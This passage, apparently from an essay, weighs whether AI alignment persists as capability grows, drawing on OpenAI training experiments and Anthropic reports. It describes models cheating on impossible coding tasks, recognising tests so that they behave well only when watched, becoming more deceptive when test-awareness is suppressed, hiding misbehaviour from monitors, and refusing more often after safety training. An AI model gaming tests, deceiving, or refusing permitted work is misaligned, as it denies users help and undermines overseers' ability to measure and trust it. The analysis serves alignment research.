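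Mowshowitz is also sceptical about the longer trend. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he argues that alignment methods are improving but abilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising until something goes badly wrong. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence that the risk is small.

Anthropic's case for safety in its *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. This resembles the developmental analogy, with earlier models in place of the younger child. One limitation Anthropic lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

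### Two experiments on how far good behaviour spreads

Comparing one released model with the next doesn't show which part of the training made the newer one behave better. OpenAI has published two experiments that changed one part at a time.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether early lessons last. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, such as stories, news articles and lecture transcripts, about AIs that face a temptation and act well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that act badly, and gave a third copy neither set.

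All three then went through the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning. This training included no safety lessons, so any difference in behaviour should have come from the documents. The researchers then tested the models in three kinds of situation, each less like the documents than the one before:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose between a good and a bad action in a fictional AI scenario | Good documents led to the best scores and bad documents to the worst |
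| Conversations | Answer without deceiving, giving harmful advice or threatening blackmail | Good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, equal to or above those of the model with neither |
| Work as an agent | Avoid secretly breaking rules, or cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

On one of the conversation tests, the model trained on text about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on text about good AIs. The researchers don't have a good explanation, but they suggest that text about AI failures of any kind may make a model more aware of them, which helps it learn good behaviour faster later.

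This is one of the closest matches to growing up, because the same model was trained on lessons about conduct and then became more capable. The lessons still affected its answers to questions about stories like the ones it had read, but mostly not how it acted elsewhere. That result is discouraging for the developmental analogy. It also makes it less likely that adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text will be enough to produce good values.

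But the experiment is a weak test of early moral education. The documents contained only about 340 million tokens, compared with the trillions in pretraining, and they described good conduct without giving the model any practice at it. A child who only heard stories about honest people, and whose parents never reacted when she lied, might not become very honest either. The researchers suggest that earlier lessons or a different mix of documents could work better. The bad lessons did not spread far either, which is reassuring about the effect of harmful internet text on models.

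Jagadeesh and colleagues instead had a model practice on difficult conversations, which they generated with a language model. The conversations covered twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each called for one of fifteen good traits. In one, a user wants to update the software of hundreds of working warehouse robots within 50 minutes, just to make their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer would suggest a safer alternative, or limit the update to a few robots and explain how to undo it.

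They then compared two models that received the same amount of reinforcement learning. For the first, 5 percent of the training consisted of these conversations, with rewards for showing the trait. The second had only standard training. They tested both on 53 measures of good behaviour that didn't come from the training conversations. The first model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three.

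In a stricter version, the extra lessons came only from conversations about health. The model still did better than the one without the lessons on 17 of 19 tests. The most striking improvement was in resisting cheating on impossible coding problems, where it scored 40 percent compared with 14 percent. Good behaviour learned from health conversations had spread to coding, which looks like a completely different field.

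The improvement seems to have come from the rewards. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the researchers rewarded good traits, but on none when they used the same kind of conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Together with the study of stories, this suggests that what a model is rewarded for doing matters more than what it reads about.

The lessons also made the model harder to corrupt. When it was instructed to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on health tests fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the score of the model with standard training fell from 0.40 to 0.14. The researchers also trained some models to give bad medical advice, to see whether this would worsen their behaviour in other areas. Behaviour worsened much less in a model that had received the lessons, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so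 reinforcement learning in general might explain the difference.

Some of the improvement came from greater caution, since the model with the lessons refused 24 percent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13 percent, and 2.7 percent in everyday conversations, up from 1.5 percent. But it usually still did better than the comparison model when neither refused. It also scored higher on tests of science and programming, so the lessons didn't make it less capable.

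These results are encouraging for the part of the developmental analogy that concerns correction during growth. They fit the idea that a child who has to be honest about a broken vase will also tend to be honest about her homework. But the researchers compared models at about the same stage of development. They didn't make a model with good values far more capable and test whether it kept them.

### Models that can recognize a test

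All of this evidence is weaker if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tempting situations when it thinks they are real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers will find misbehaviour in 1 percent of them. If its successor has the same tendency but recognizes nine-tenths of its tests, the figure drops to 0.2 percent. The measured rate has fallen by four-fifths, though the new model behaves no better in real use.

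There are signs that models notice when they are being tested. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports about 30 percent more test awareness in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, though more because of how it worded its refusals than because its reasoning had changed. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called that result moderately concerning, and its risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

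Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this problem by basing 16 of their 53 tests on real use of OpenAI's products. The model with the extra lessons did better on 14 of the 16, so it hadn't only learned to perform well in artificial tests. But its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37, given the overall average of 9.1 ((53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) ÷ 37). Awareness of tests could explain part of that gap, although the two groups of tests also measured different things.

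Parents have a similar problem with a teenager who behaves well whenever they are in the room, but they can ask her teachers or neighbours how she behaves elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for a model is monitoring it in ordinary use, which has the advantage that the situations are real. However, this finds only the misbehaviour that the monitor recognizes, and a more capable model may be better at hiding it.

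Developers also change their methods between models, so a newer model may have more computation, different training text and new safety lessons all at once. If it behaves well, that shows the developer's efforts kept up with the model's abilities, but not that the old methods would have worked on the new model. A cleaner experiment would keep the lessons the same and vary only how capable the model is, which neither of the OpenAI studies did.

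Finally, these models are not yet fully superhuman. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is still far from able to replace its researchers and engineers, so people can still judge much of what the models do. The kind of ability also matters, because a model that understood computer security better than all of its auditors would gain a new way to hide its mistakes, while a model wouldn't gain one just by proving a theorem that no mathematician could prove.
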